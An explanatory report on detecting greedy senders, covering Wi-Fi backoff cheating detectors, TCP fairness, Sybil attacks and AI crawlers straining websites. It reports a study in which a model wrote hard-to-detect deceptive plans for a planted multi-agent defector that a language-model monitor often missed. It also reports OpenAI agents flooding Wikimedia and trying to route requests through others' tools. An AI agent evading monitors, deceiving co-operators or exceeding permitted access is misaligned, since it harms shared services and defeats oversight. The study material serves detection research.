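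Random waits create a loophole if an agent can collect several tickets and use the one with the shortest wait. If waits are drawn uniformly from 0 to 60 seconds, one ticket averages 30 seconds, but the shortest of *k* tickets averages 60/(*k* + 1) seconds, or about 5.5 seconds for ten tickets. The server can close the loophole by allowing each account only one live ticket and returning that same ticket for any further requests, including parallel ones.

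A ticketed wait, like any other, does not add capacity, so some agents that return on time may be refused again. A server that handles 15 requests a minute could space the return times four seconds apart, but it would then be running a schedule and would have to keep those slots free.

### What it costs to check a wait

Receiver-assigned backoff needs new fields in Wi-Fi's messages and new behaviour from every station. TCP's nonce needed changes at both ends of a connection, while QUIC's check needs a change only in the server, which may be why it has spread further. API providers have an advantage over the designers of Wi-Fi and TCP because they can impose a rule on their own service. A provider can store return times without cooperation from the agent's software. Signed tickets require that cooperation, so agents with older retry code would lose their place until their operators updated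 it.

The party that issues the waits also has to be trustworthy. An AI provider may run its own agents on the same servers as its customers' agents, and could give its own agents shorter waits. Joint coin-flipping would stop the provider from biasing a customer's wait, but it could still agree on a wait of zero with its own agent, as the colluding Wi-Fi nodes did. An outside auditor could compare the waits issued to each group of accounts if the provider supplied complete records.

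Each of these checks also assumes that the gatekeeper can recognise a returning sender. Kyasanur and Vaidya noted that a receiver cannot effectively penalise a station that changes its network address from packet to packet, and Cárdenas and colleagues required identities that others can verify. For an API, the natural identity is the account, and a ticket can hold an agent to its wait only if opening another account is more trouble than waiting.

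## Detecting greed from traffic

A gatekeeper often cannot impose the new messages or rules needed to make a wait checkable. The owner of a café hotspot, for example, has to serve whatever Wi-Fi cards the customers bring. Such a gatekeeper can only watch the traffic and judge from many waits whether a station follows the standard. Raya and colleagues built DOMINO for this situation. The software runs in or near the access point and needs no change to the stations or the standard. The 2004 version covered only cheating on uploads, and the 2006 version added downloads.

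### One test for each way of cheating

DOMINO records traffic for a monitoring period, which lasted 10 seconds in the simulations. It then runs a series of tests on each active station, each looking for signs of one kind of cheating, and gives one verdict per station.

| Cheat | What the access point measures | What makes a station suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming other stations' frames so that they back off for longer | How often each station has to resend | It resends much less than the others do on average |
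| Skipping part of the short fixed interval before the backoff | Idle time after an acknowledgement | It repeatedly sends too early |
| Announcing an overlong transmission so that others stay silent | Announced and actual length | It regularly announces far more than it uses |
| Drawing backoffs from a small window | Average backoff | Its average is below 90% of a reference value |
| The same | Longest backoff in the period | It is below half the normal window |
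| Jamming a rival's downloads and forging the rival's acknowledgements | Download speeds, and replies to dummy frames | It gets most of the traffic, and dummy frames get replies |

The last cheat exploits TCP. When the cheater jams data sent to a rival, the rival's server gets no acknowledgements, treats this as congestion and slows down, which frees capacity for the cheater. In simulation, jamming 30% of the rival's frames cut the rival's throughput to zero. The cheater also forges acknowledgements to hide the losses from the access point. DOMINO detects this by sending frames to stations that don't exist, since any acknowledgement of such a frame must be forged. This reveals that there is a cheater on the network but not which station it is, so the access point has to monitor download speeds for longer to identify it.

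DOMINO flags a station that fails any one of its tests. This catches a station that cheats in only one way, but it also accumulates the tests' false positives. If six independent tests each wrongly flag 1% of compliant stations, together they wrongly flag about 6%. Raya and colleagues mention a weighted sum of the test results as an alternative, with more weight on tests that a bad radio signal cannot affect.

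### Measuring a wait from outside

Choosing small backoffs is the easiest way to cheat and the hardest to detect. DOMINO's main test estimates a station's backoff by adding up the idle slots between two of its transmissions. Suppose station M sends a frame, the channel is idle for 4 slots, another station sends, the channel is idle for 7 more slots, and M sends again. M's countdown froze while the other station was sending, so its backoff was 11 slots. If a collision occurs in between, the access point discards the measurement because it cannot identify which stations collided.

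DOMINO compares the station's average backoff with the access point's own. The access point follows the standard and competes for the same channel, so its backoff is a sample of compliant behaviour under current conditions. If the access point has sent too little to give a reliable average, DOMINO uses a calculated value instead.

This test assumes that M always had a frame to send. But TCP often makes a sender pause, so the 11 idle slots might be a 2-slot backoff plus 9 slots in which M had no frame ready, and a cheater would appear to back off for long enough. DOMINO therefore has a second test, which counts only the idle time between two frames that M sends with no other station transmitting in between. On a busy channel, another station would almost certainly have transmitted during a long pause, so M probably had its second frame ready and the idle time was all backoff.

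The simulations had eight stations 50 metres from the access point, and one of them cheated. When the stations sent constant streams of data, the first test worked well and the second was useless, because the average wait between consecutive frames was too small to compare reliably. With TCP file transfers, the results were reversed. DOMINO needs both tests because users may send either kind of traffic.

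Raya and colleagues also built a prototype with two real stations uploading data. As they cut the cheater's window from 15 to 0, its average backoff fell and its throughput rose. The other station's backoff grew because the extra collisions made it double its window. Cheating thus widened the difference in backoff that DOMINO uses to detect cheating. The prototype had only one cheater and one victim, so it could not show how often DOMINO would flag compliant stations on a crowded network.

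The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the number of observed waits. If a compliant station draws from 0 to 31, the average of *m* waits has a mean of 15.5 and a standard deviation of about 9.2/√*m*. With ten waits, a compliant station's average falls below the 90% line (13.95) by chance about 30% of the time. With 350 waits, the number Raya and colleagues expect from each of 50 stations in 10 seconds, this happens about 0.08% of the time. Even then, an access point that judges 50 stations six times a minute would raise a false alarm about every four minutes.

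Requiring repeated failures reduces false alarms. *Performance Comparison of Detection Schemes for MAC Layer Misbehavior* (Cárdenas, Radosavac and Baras, 2006) describes DOMINO with a counter that rises by one when a station fails the test and falls by one, but not below zero, when it passes. The alarm sounds only when the counter exceeds a limit *K*. When each test covers ten waits, a compliant station fails 30% of the time. It sets off a false alarm after about 34 waits on average without the counter, and after about 1,200 with *K* = 3. A blatant cheater that draws from half the normal window fails almost every time, so the counter delays its detection only from 10 waits to 40.

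DOMINO assumes that the access point is trustworthy and that Wi-Fi's authentication stops stations from changing their addresses at will. Raya and colleagues also consider only one cheater at a time. Several cheaters would distort any test that compares a station with the average of the others, although the backoff tests are safer because they compare it with the access point. Stations that are out of range of each other cause false alarms, as they did for Kyasanur and Vaidya. Raya and colleagues reduced these alarms by loosening the tolerances, which also lets mild cheating pass.

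### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

A fixed monitoring period is longer than necessary for a blatant cheater and may be too short for a careful one. Radosavac, Baras and Koutsopoulos (2005), in *A Framework for MAC Protocol Misbehavior Detection in Wireless Networks*, instead update the evidence after every wait and stop when it is strong enough. They use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s:

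1. Let *f*₀(*x*) be the probability that a compliant station waits *x* slots, and *f*₁(*x*) the probability that a cheater does.
2. After each observed wait, add ln(*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*)) to a running total *S*. Waits that are more typical of a cheater raise *S*, and the others lower it.
3. If *S* reaches an upper threshold *a*, declare the station a cheater. If it falls below a lower threshold *b*, clear it. Otherwise, observe another wait.

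The thresholds follow from the errors that the operator is willing to accept. If *P*FA is the probability of flagging a compliant station and *P*M the probability of clearing a cheater, then approximately

*a* = ln((1 − *P*M)/*P*FA) and *b* = ln(*P*M/(1 − *P*FA)).

Wald showed that no test with the same error probabilities needs fewer observations on average.

Suppose waits of 0 to 15 slots count as short and waits of 16 to 31 as long. A compliant station draws each kind half the time, while a cheater draws a short wait three times out of four. Each short wait then adds ln(0.75/0.5) = 0.41 to the total, and each long one subtracts 0.69. With *P*FA = 1% and *P*M = 10%, the thresholds are 4.50 and −2.29. The sequence short, short, long, short takes the total to 0.41, 0.81, 0.12 and 0.52, so the observer keeps watching. Starting from zero, it would take twelve short waits in a row to declare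 the station a cheater, or four long ones to declare it compliant.

An access point that monitors continuously has to restart the test each time it clears a station. This also stops a station from building up credit through good behaviour and spending it on a long spell of cheating. Cárdenas and colleagues argue that the useful measures are then the time until detection and the time between false alarms. Their formulas give these averages for the example, with *P*M kept at 10%:

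| Chance that one test flags a compliant station | Waits until a cheater is detected | Waits between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 32 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 68 | 160,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 103 | 16 million |

Making false alarms 10,000 times rarer only triples the time to detection. This is worthwhile because a busy network runs so many tests. In the example, a hotspot that carries 1,750 frames a second would have a false alarm almost every second at the first setting but only every two and a half hours at the last. Cárdenas and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations accepted a false alarm probability of 1%, which produced roughly 700 false alarms a minute in their own simulations.

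Their comparison confirmed that the sequential test is the best of those they studied. They also proposed a third method, a running sum based on the same intuition as DOMINO, but it performs better and does not require the operator to specify how a cheater behaves.

### A cheater who knows the test

The example assumed that the detector is given the probability distribution of the cheater's waits. A clever cheater would choose its waits to avoid detection. For instance, if an access point raised an alarm after ten short waits in a row, a cheater could wait zero slots nine times and then take one long wait.

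Radosavac, Baras and Koutsopoulos therefore look for the test that does best against the worst cheater, an approach called minimax. The cheater in their model knows the test and wants to remain undetected for as long as possible, but it also insists on a certain gain. Against one compliant station with waits spread evenly from 0 to *W*, a cheater with an average wait of E[*X*] goes first with probability

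1 − E[*X*]/*W*.

With *W* = 32, a compliant station waits 16 slots on average and wins half the time. To win 62.5% of the time, a gain of a quarter, a cheater has to cut its average wait to 12 slots.

Among the patterns of waiting that average 12, the cheater wants the one that adds least to *S* per wait. This is an exponential distribution, in which the probability of a wait of length *x* is proportional to e^(−μ*x*) for some positive μ, so each length is slightly less likely than the next shorter one, by a constant factor. The cheater still takes waits of every length, so no single wait reveals the cheating. If the detector uses the sequential test designed for this pattern, neither side can do better by changing only its own method. Against this test, a cheater that uses any other pattern with at least the same gain will be caught at least as soon, on average.

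In their calculations, about 40 waits were enough to give a 90% chance of detecting the cheater that waited 12 slots on average. A cheater that averaged 14 slots, which gains only an eighth, could typically transmit 150 to 180 times before being detected. By then it had made about 17 to 20 transmissions more than its fair share, compared with about 8 for the cheater that averaged 12. Detection therefore limits how fast a patient cheater gains more than it limits the total gain. Radosavac and colleagues accept this and set the test to ignore cheating that has little effect on others.

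The numbers are for one cheater and one compliant station that always have data to send, and an observer that hears every transmission. Strong radio interference raised the number of waits needed for detection by 85% to 120%. Two cheaters that cooperate are also harder to catch. *Detecting IEEE 802.11 MAC layer misbehavior in ad hoc networks* (Radosavac, Cárdenas and colleagues, 2007) simulated pairs that coordinate their waits so that one usually goes first. An observer that tested each station separately took up to twice as long to detect a fairly aggressive pair as to detect a single cheater, and up to three times as long to detect a mild pair.

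### Detecting senders that ignore congestion

A router can measure how fast packets arrive and how many it drops, but it cannot measure a TCP sender's backoff. *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* (Floyd and Fall, 1999) proposed tests that need little more than those two measurements. One checks whether a flow (the packets of one connection) arrives faster than a TCP flow would with the same losses.

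The limit follows from TCP's additive increase and multiplicative decrease. Suppose the window swings between *W*/2 and *W*, with one loss each time it reaches *W*. At one packet per round trip, the climb takes *W*/2 round trips with an average window of 3*W*/4, so the sender transmits 3*W*²/8 packets per loss. The loss rate *p* is therefore 8/(3*W*²), which gives *W* = √(8/(3*p*)). With packets of *B* bytes and a round-trip time of *R* seconds, the average rate is

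(3*W*/4) × *B*/*R* ≈ 1.22*B*/(*R*√*p*).

A flow that stays below this rate is called TCP-friendly. With 1,500-byte packets, a round-trip time of 0.1 seconds and 1% packet loss, the limit is about 183 kilobytes per second. If packet loss rises to 4%, the limit falls to about 92 kilobytes per second.

The formula also gives a test of whether a flow responds to congestion at all. If the loss rate rises by a factor of *x*, a compliant flow should slow down by a factor of about √*x*. For example, a flow that always sends 150 kilobytes per second is below the limit at 1% losses. If losses quadruple, a TCP sender would halve its rate, but this flow doesn't slow down, so it exceeds the new limit and also fails the test of responsiveness.

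The response test doesn't require the router to know the round-trip time, which depends on the whole path. But it doesn't measure the rate a flow starts from, so a sender that takes ten times its share will pass if it halves its rate when the test calls for it. The TCP-friendly limit would catch that sender if the router had a good estimate of *R*, but a router that knows only its own part of the path has to assume a short round trip, which makes the limit too high. Both tests also judge each flow separately, so they don't catch a user who opens nine well-behaved connections.

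### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false accusations when greed is rare. Suppose a provider monitors 1,000 agents, of which 10 are greedy. Its detector flags 95% of greedy agents and has a false alarm rate of 2%. In one period, the expected numbers are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy agents | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Compliant agents | 19.8 | 970.2 | 990 |

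Only about a third of the flags (9.5 of 29.3) are correct. Detecting every greedy agent would raise that share only to 34%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.2% would raise it to 83%.

The provider could also wait for a second flag. If errors in different periods are independent, about 9 greedy agents but only 0.4 compliant ones get flagged twice in a row, and 96% of double flags are correct. Independence is a fair assumption in Wi-Fi, where most errors come from chance, but it is doubtful for AI agents. A compliant agent whose job naturally comes in bursts may get a flag in every period, so waiting for more flags would not clear it. Synchronised demand also makes errors dependent between agents, since a single burst can make hundreds of compliant agents look greedy at once.

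The harm from a false alarm depends on how the provider responds. A slightly longer wait does little harm to a compliant agent, but a suspended account can stop its user's work.

### Planted defectors in a fishing game

Another approach is to have a language model read what the agents write to each other and pick out the uncooperative one. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues tested this in *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2026) using GovSim, a simulation of shared resources by Piatti and colleagues. Four agents fish from one lake and talk before deciding how much to catch. In the standard example, the lake holds 100 units of fish and can replace up to 40 a month, so each agent can safely take 10 a month. A run lasts 12 months.

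The researchers made one of the four agents uncooperative, in one of six ways:

- greedy exploitation, or taking far more than a fair share;
- strategic deception, or promising restraint and then breaking the promise;
- threats to empty the lake if the others object;
- punishment, or taking a large amount after someone else exceeds a limit;
- first-mover advantage, or taking a lot early so that the others must adapt;
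- panic buying, or taking a lot for fear that the others will do so first.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five month-by-month plans for the planted agent and discarded those that broke the rules. It scored the rest on criteria that included how much the agent would gain and how hard the plan would be to detect, then revised the best plan after every month. Human annotators checked 30 runs and found the intended behaviour in 29.

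The results below are averages over the six behaviours.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months, all cooperative | The same, one planted agent | Average months, all cooperative | The same, one planted agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 20% | 12 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 0% | 12 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 0% | 10 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 0% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 33% | 20% | 6.7 | 4.6 |
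| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1.0 |

Cooperative groups were perfectly stable only with the two GPT models, although the paper's summary makes this claim about cooperative groups in general. Mistral 7B's agents emptied the lake in the first month even without a planted agent. According to the summary, any of the behaviours can cause collapse within 1 to 7 rounds, and one planted agent did have a large and clear effect on the GPT groups. First-mover and greedy agents caused the fastest collapse, while groups with a punishing agent lasted longest because it acted only after another agent had taken too much.

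The planted agents were closer to saboteurs than to ordinary greedy agents. The full procedure, which included scoring and revising the plans, reduced a combined measure of the group's health to 16% of its normal level. A single plan without scoring or revision reduced it to 51%. An agent that takes too much because of a careless prompt would probably do less damage than one whose plan a second model keeps improving.

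To detect uncooperative agents, another GPT model read the task description and the conversation so far, then named one agent or none. It used either a list of 12 psychological warning signs, such as manipulation and lack of remorse, or a short prompt written for this task. The short prompt did better. Threats and greedy exploitation were easy to detect, but both methods missed most cases of strategic deception and panic buying.

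The detector's success with greedy agents is less impressive because it reads conversations, and these agents were instructed to be openly selfish. In a sample plan, the agent announces in the first month that it will extract the maximum. The detector's usefulness also depends heavily on its false alarm rate, as the base-rate example shows, but Kulshreshtha and colleagues don't report one. It is therefore unclear how often the detector would accuse someone in a group of four cooperative agents.

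A gatekeeper that measured catches would have an easier task. An agent that promises to take 10 and takes 25 is hard to recognise from its promises, but its catch exceeds the limit in the first month. However, catches alone would not show whether an agent took too much out of greed or to punish others.

### What a gatekeeper can measure about AI agents

An API provider usually cannot read agents' conversations with each other, and an agent can call a web service without talking to anyone. The provider can instead look for three signals of greed in its request logs.

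The most useful measurement is the gap between a refusal and the next attempt. DOMINO's second backoff test works because it measures only when a station must have had something to send. A refusal gives the provider the same certainty, because the agent wanted service at that moment. If the same request returns after 2 seconds, the agent waited 2 seconds. A long gap is harder to interpret, since the agent may have given up or turned to something else. If the refusal specified a 30-second wait, one early return is a violation. If it specified none, the provider can only compare the gap with the convention of random backoff. Under full jitter, a compliant client may draw a wait close to zero, so the provider would have to collect many gaps and test them as in Wi-Fi. Stating a wait in every refusal takes little effort and makes detection easier.

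The second signal is how an agent responds when refusals become more common, which corresponds to Floyd and Fall's response test. The provider should count attempts per minute, including retries, not attempts per completed job. If 5% of attempts fail and an agent retries until it succeeds, it needs 1.05 attempts per job on average. If 20% fail, it needs 1.25, even if it waits correctly each time. A compliant agent therefore makes more attempts per job during an overload but spreads them over a longer time. No standard specifies how much an API client should slow down, so there is no counterpart to the factor of √*x*. The provider can either look only for agents that don't slow down at all or publish its own rule.

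An agent's share of capacity relative to its peers' is the weakest signal of greed. Raya and colleagues rejected throughput as evidence of cheating in Wi-Fi because a video stream naturally uses much more than a phone call. AI agents' needs vary even more. An agent rewriting a large program may make thousands of calls in an afternoon, while one managing a calendar makes a few a day. A large share is a reason to examine an agent's retries, much as DOMINO uses download speed to decide what to examine more closely.

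Detection works well in Wi-Fi because the standard defines normal behaviour. Every compliant station draws its backoff from the same range, so *f*₀ is known before the first observation. A later extension, 802.11e, weakened this advantage by giving voice, video and other traffic different windows. Raya and colleagues left detection under 802.11e to future work because the access point could no longer identify which backoff it was measuring or what to compare it with. No document defines *f*₀ for AI agents. Their request patterns depend on the task, the model's speed, the retry library and the time of day, and can change abruptly when an operator switches models.

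A provider could compare each agent with its own past, but an agent that has been greedy from the start would then look normal. Comparing it with agents that do similar work avoids this problem but fails if greed is common in the group. If a popular framework shipped with a loop that retried too soon, most agents built on it would be greedy, and the few that waited long enough would stand out. DOMINO suggests a better reference. The provider could run a few clients that follow the rule exactly and send realistic requests through the same queue, then compare other agents' waits and success rates with theirs.

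All of this requires the provider to know which requests come from the same agent. Suppose 20 agents share one account key. The server refuses a request from agent A and tells it to wait 30 seconds, and agent B sends an unrelated request 2 seconds later. In the logs, this looks like an early retry by the account. To distinguish the two cases, the provider needs an identifier for each agent as well as for the account, and the operator assigns the agent identifiers.

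## Greed spread over many identities

An operator that assigns identifiers to its own agents can also invent new ones. Every rate limit, test and penalty applies to a unit, such as a connection, an account or a network address. Identity splitting spreads one party's demand over many units so that the demand from each looks modest. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack when the identities are fake.

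If a server gives every connection an equal share, a user with *k* connections gets *k*/(*k* + *m*) of the capacity, where *m* is the number of connections everyone else has in total. Nine TCP connections competing with a rival's one therefore take 90% of a link. The same formula applies to accounts or sub-agents if the server divides its capacity equally among those. In the table, ten users share a server that handles 60 requests a minute, and nine of them have one account each.

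| Accounts held by the tenth user | Tenth user's requests per minute | Each other user's requests per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 15 | 5 |
| 9 | 30 | 3.3 |
| 51 | 51 | 1 |

In the last row, every account gets one request a minute, so a provider that compares accounts would find perfectly equal shares.

Splitting also weakens detection and penalties. A statistical test that needs about 40 waits to catch a cheater will usually miss one that changes its address after every ten. Limiting each account to one live retry ticket also fails if accounts are free, because a user with ten accounts can still use the shortest of ten waits.

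An agent can split its demand without intending to cheat. It may hand parts of a research job to 20 sub-agents because that is faster, and if the server gives each sub-agent its own allowance, the user gets 20 shares. A provider can prevent this by counting sub-agents' usage against the account that started them. But an account can also cover too many people. If 5,000 researchers at a university share one account, a penalty for one greedy agent slows them all down. Limits and penalties should apply to a single accountable party, but a gatekeeper often cannot identify that party.

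### Why fake identities are hard to exclude

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked how a computer on a network can tell whether two strangers are really different parties. It can rely on a trusted authority to vouch for them. Without one, it has to set a task that a single party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. Douceur proved four limits on this approach:

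- A cheater with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants, since the test has to be easy enough for the weakest to pass.
- If the tests are not simultaneous, one cheater can create any number of identities, because the same computer can take one test after another.
- If accepted identities can vouch for new ones, a group of cheaters that is large enough to supply the required vouchers can admit any number of fakes.
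- Vouching also fails if honest participants run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest participants and ten vouchers per newcomer, even the weakest cheater can get 100 identities by approaching a different ten each time.

Douceur concluded that large systems cannot avoid these problems in practice without a central authority. The authority may be implicit, as when a system identifies computers by network addresses that some organisation allocates. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, which classified 90 papers, found no general solution. Resource tests were the most common proposal, even though Douceur had shown that they cannot prevent the attack in practice.

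An API provider is better placed because it can act as the authority itself. It can require a payment card or phone number, which doesn't prove that each person has only one account but makes extra accounts more expensive. Splitting then benefits a user only if the extra capacity is worth more than another account costs. Free trial accounts bring that cost close to zero. A public website that serves visitors without accounts is in much the same position as the systems Douceur analysed.

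### Fairness between connections or between people

TCP and many router schemes try to give each connection, or flow, a roughly equal rate. Briscoe (2007), in *Flow Rate Fairness*, objected that this divides the wrong thing among the wrong parties. People and companies can have a claim to fair treatment, but a flow is only a transfer between two programs. Briscoe compared equal flow rates to calling food rations fair because the boxes are all the same size, no matter how many each person gets. A user can exploit the rule by opening more flows or keeping them running longer.

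Users can also help one another split their traffic into more flows. Suppose three pairs of computers relay parts of each other's traffic, so that their three flows appear as nine on a congested link. A fourth pair that uses a single flow then gets 10% of the link, and each of the colluding pairs gets 30%.

Briscoe proposed measuring the congestion that each user causes, which is the user's sending rate multiplied by the share of traffic lost and by time. In one example, two users send 200 and 300 kilobits per second into a link that carries 450. A tenth of the traffic is lost, so in half a second the first user causes 10 kilobits of congestion and the second causes 15. If the second user splits the traffic into three flows of 100 kilobits per second, each flow causes 5 kilobits of congestion and the total is still 15. An internet provider could include a monthly congestion allowance in each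 customer's flat fee.

For an API, the closest equivalent is the number of an account's requests that the server refuses. An agent that polled 30 times a second, like those in Anthropic's job-queue experiment, would use up an allowance of 10,000 refusals in under six minutes. Opening more connections or starting sub-agents would not help it, but opening more accounts would if each came with a fresh allowance. How well the measure works therefore still depends on what an account costs.

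Floyd and Allman (2008) responded to Briscoe in *Comments on the Usefulness of Simple Best-Effort Traffic*, without attempting a full rebuttal. They defended rough equality between flows because it requires little of routers or contracts, had worked for 20 years "however imperfectly", and gives every user some of the capacity. They also doubted that people agree on "you get what you pay for" as a goal. But they conceded that equality between flows is hard to enforce, and that nobody had settled how many connections one user may open. The web standard of the time set a yielding norm that browsers should keep no more than two connections open to any server.

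Other replies questioned Briscoe's economics and the importance of the problem. Antonov (2007) argued in a mailing-list post, *why fair sharing?*, that internet providers maximise profit and therefore care about their most profitable customers, not about sharing out costs. Zapletal and Kuipers (2023) found in *Slowdown as a Metric for Congestion Control Fairness* that unequal flow rates do not in themselves slow users down. This supports Briscoe's view that flow rates are a poor measure, but also suggests that inequality between flows does less harm than Briscoe feared.

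Commercial practice has since moved towards Briscoe's choice of unit. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention* (Brown, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) reports that most mechanisms that isolate internet traffic work per user rather than per flow, and that providers hold customers to the speed they have paid for. The paper therefore suggests that competition between senders' congestion control rarely determines how much bandwidth each sender gets, though it presents this as a hypothesis that needs more measurement. *Principles for Internet Congestion Management* (Brown, Gran Alcoz and colleagues) goes further, proposing that shares of a congested link should follow payments along the whole chain of providers.

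These arrangements work because every customer has a contract with a provider. A website has no contract with most of its visitors.

### What crawlers did to shared websites

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically, for instance to collect training data for language models. By convention, a site uses a file called robots.txt to list the pages that crawlers should avoid, and a crawler gives its name in a text field called the user agent. Both conventions are voluntary, so a crawler can ignore the file and put any name in the field.

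The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has published some of the best measurements of the load. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reported that bandwidth used to download images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of bots. Bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the requests that use the most resources. People tend to read the same popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps copies of these in data centres near them. Crawlers also read pages that hardly anyone visits, and those requests must go to a core data centre.

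The extra load leaves less room for sudden demand. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a long video of a 1980 debate, and Wikimedia's network traffic doubled. Some of its connections were full for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Mueller and colleagues wrote that the network should have been able to handle the increase.

Petrillo and Müller reported in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a 2025 presentation to the IETF, that some crawlers ignored robots.txt, got around rate limits and gave false identities. They did not name the crawlers. They also said that large companies do not always know what their own crawlers are doing, and that several teams may download the same data. Poor coordination inside a company may therefore cause part of the excess traffic, although the company still benefits from the data.

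Disguised bots can fool even a site that is looking for them. In May and June 2025, Wikipedia recorded a rise in visits, many of them apparently from Brazil. After improving its bot detection, Wikimedia attributed much of the rise to bots that imitated human visitors, according to heise's report *Wikipedia*.

Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) recounts similar trouble at code-hosting sites. Drew DeVault, who founded one of these sites, SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 that crawlers ignored robots.txt and came from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly home internet connections. Each address, he said, made no more than one request in any period SourceHut tried to measure. A per-address limit cannot catch these crawlers because no single address makes enough requests to reach the limit.

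Site operators rarely know who is behind disguised traffic, but in August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of sending it. Cloudflare said that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests arrived from undeclared addresses, labeled as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused it with another company's service, and that an assistant fetching a page to answer a user's question is not a crawler. The second argument is a somewhat plausible reading of robots.txt, which long predates such assistants, but the request puts the same load on the server either way.

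Crawlers that do identify themselves can still burden a site. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026), by the operator of a 1.5-million-page database of philanthropic donors, counted 214 page loads by bots for each one by a person. Amazon's AI search crawler read 117,000 pages a day and had never sent the site a visitor, so the operator blocked it. This is one site's experience, but it shows that crawlers have an incentive to disguise themselves, because those that give their real names are easy to block and a disguised one may get through.

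By 2026 the traffic also came from AI agents. In October, Wikimedia said that agents operated by OpenAI had sent millions of automated requests to its servers and hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which answers questions from a database of facts. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), Wikimedia thinks this traffic may have contributed to an outage in May, when half of outside queries timed out. Wikimedia's own staff had to work out who was responsible. OpenAI was examining the reported activity, according to Mogavero's *OpenAI e Wikipedia, milioni di richieste* (2026).

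Some of these agents apparently tried to use another party's identity. InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026) reports that they changed a citation tool's settings in a way that might have let them fetch data from other sites through it. They also tried and failed to fetch data through a public note-taking service. Requests relayed this way would appear to come from Wikimedia. Wikimedia allows bots to edit if they are disclosed and the community approves them, but nobody had approved these.

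Critics have said that sites should offer crawlers a better option than crawling. The software developer Simon Willison saw no excuse for crawling Wikipedia when it provides bulk downloads. But a commenter on Mueller and colleagues' article pointed out that Wikimedia had offered no public bulk download of its media files for over a decade. Mueller answered that bots also scrape material available in bulk, probably because their owners prefer one tool that works on every site.

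Under Wikimedia's bot policy, bots should download media over at most two connections at once and at no more than 25 megabits per second. If Wikimedia's 144 million files average 4 megabytes, a crawler that complied would need almost six years to copy them all. One that posed as 100 separate crawlers could finish in three weeks, so a low limit with no alternative protects the server only from crawlers willing to obey it.

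### Making each identity cost something

Websites and standards bodies have been working on several responses, which differ in what they prove and who bears the cost.

| Response | What it proves | How a greedy party can evade it | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-work page | The visitor's computer did some work | Do more work | A delay, and the browser must run scripts |
| Signed request | Which operator's key signed it | Leave requests unsigned or register more operators | None for people, but bot operators must manage keys |
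| Identifier tied to an accountable party | Who answers for the agent | Borrow or buy someone else's identity | An identity check and possible tracking |

A proof-of-work page makes a browser solve a puzzle before it can see the site. The best-known example is Anubis, a free program that many open-source projects adopted in 2025. The site sends a random text, and the browser looks for a number that, hashed with the text, gives a code beginning with a set number of zeros. If the code must begin with 16 binary zeros, the browser needs 2¹⁶, or about 65,500, attempts on average, while the site can check the answer by hashing once. The site then gives the browser a temporary pass. Douceur described a nearly identical puzzle for testing identity.

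Douceur's first two limits apply. Suppose an old phone can compute 100,000 hashes per second and a rented server 10 million. The phone solves the puzzle in about two-thirds of a second and the server in 0.007 seconds. A harder puzzle slows both by the same factor. Because the site tests visitors as they arrive, a crawler can also collect passes one after another. If each pass lasts a week, the server could hold about 92 million at once.

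Yet these pages stopped a lot of traffic at first. When GNOME, which makes desktop software for Linux, put Anubis in front of its code-hosting site in March 2025, only about 3% of 81,000 requests over two and a half hours got through. This was probably because many crawlers did not run the page's script at all. Mueller and colleagues had noticed that only a fraction of Wikimedia's most resource-intensive traffic ran scripts as browsers do. A page that works for this reason stops working once crawlers run scripts, and in August 2025 the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that crawlers had learned to solve the puzzles.

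Results from image and click puzzles meant for people (CAPTCHAs) are similarly hard to interpret. On PatronView's site, visitors solved only 0.24% of them in 2026, and its operator concluded that bots don't even try. But the figure does not show how many people gave up. Such barriers certainly hinder some honest visitors. Phone users waited up to two minutes for GNOME's page when the puzzle was set too hard, and visitors who switch off scripts cannot get in at all. Crawlers run by archives and researchers face the same barrier as other crawlers.

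### Signing requests

Petrillo and Müller noted that anyone can pretend to be "AIbot". Web Bot Auth, a method that an IETF working group took up in 2025, is meant to prevent such impersonation. It uses a pair of linked keys, one secret and one public:

1. A bot's operator publishes the public key at a fixed place on its own web domain.
2. For each request, the bot uses the secret key to sign the name of the site it is visiting, the current time and an expiry time.
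3. It attaches the signature and the address of the public key.
4. The site fetches the public key, usually once, and checks the signature.

Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, and the expiry time limits how long someone could reuse an intercepted request. OpenAI announced in 2025 that the agent in ChatGPT would sign its requests this way. A site can then apply one limit to all of an operator's signed traffic, however many network addresses it comes from.

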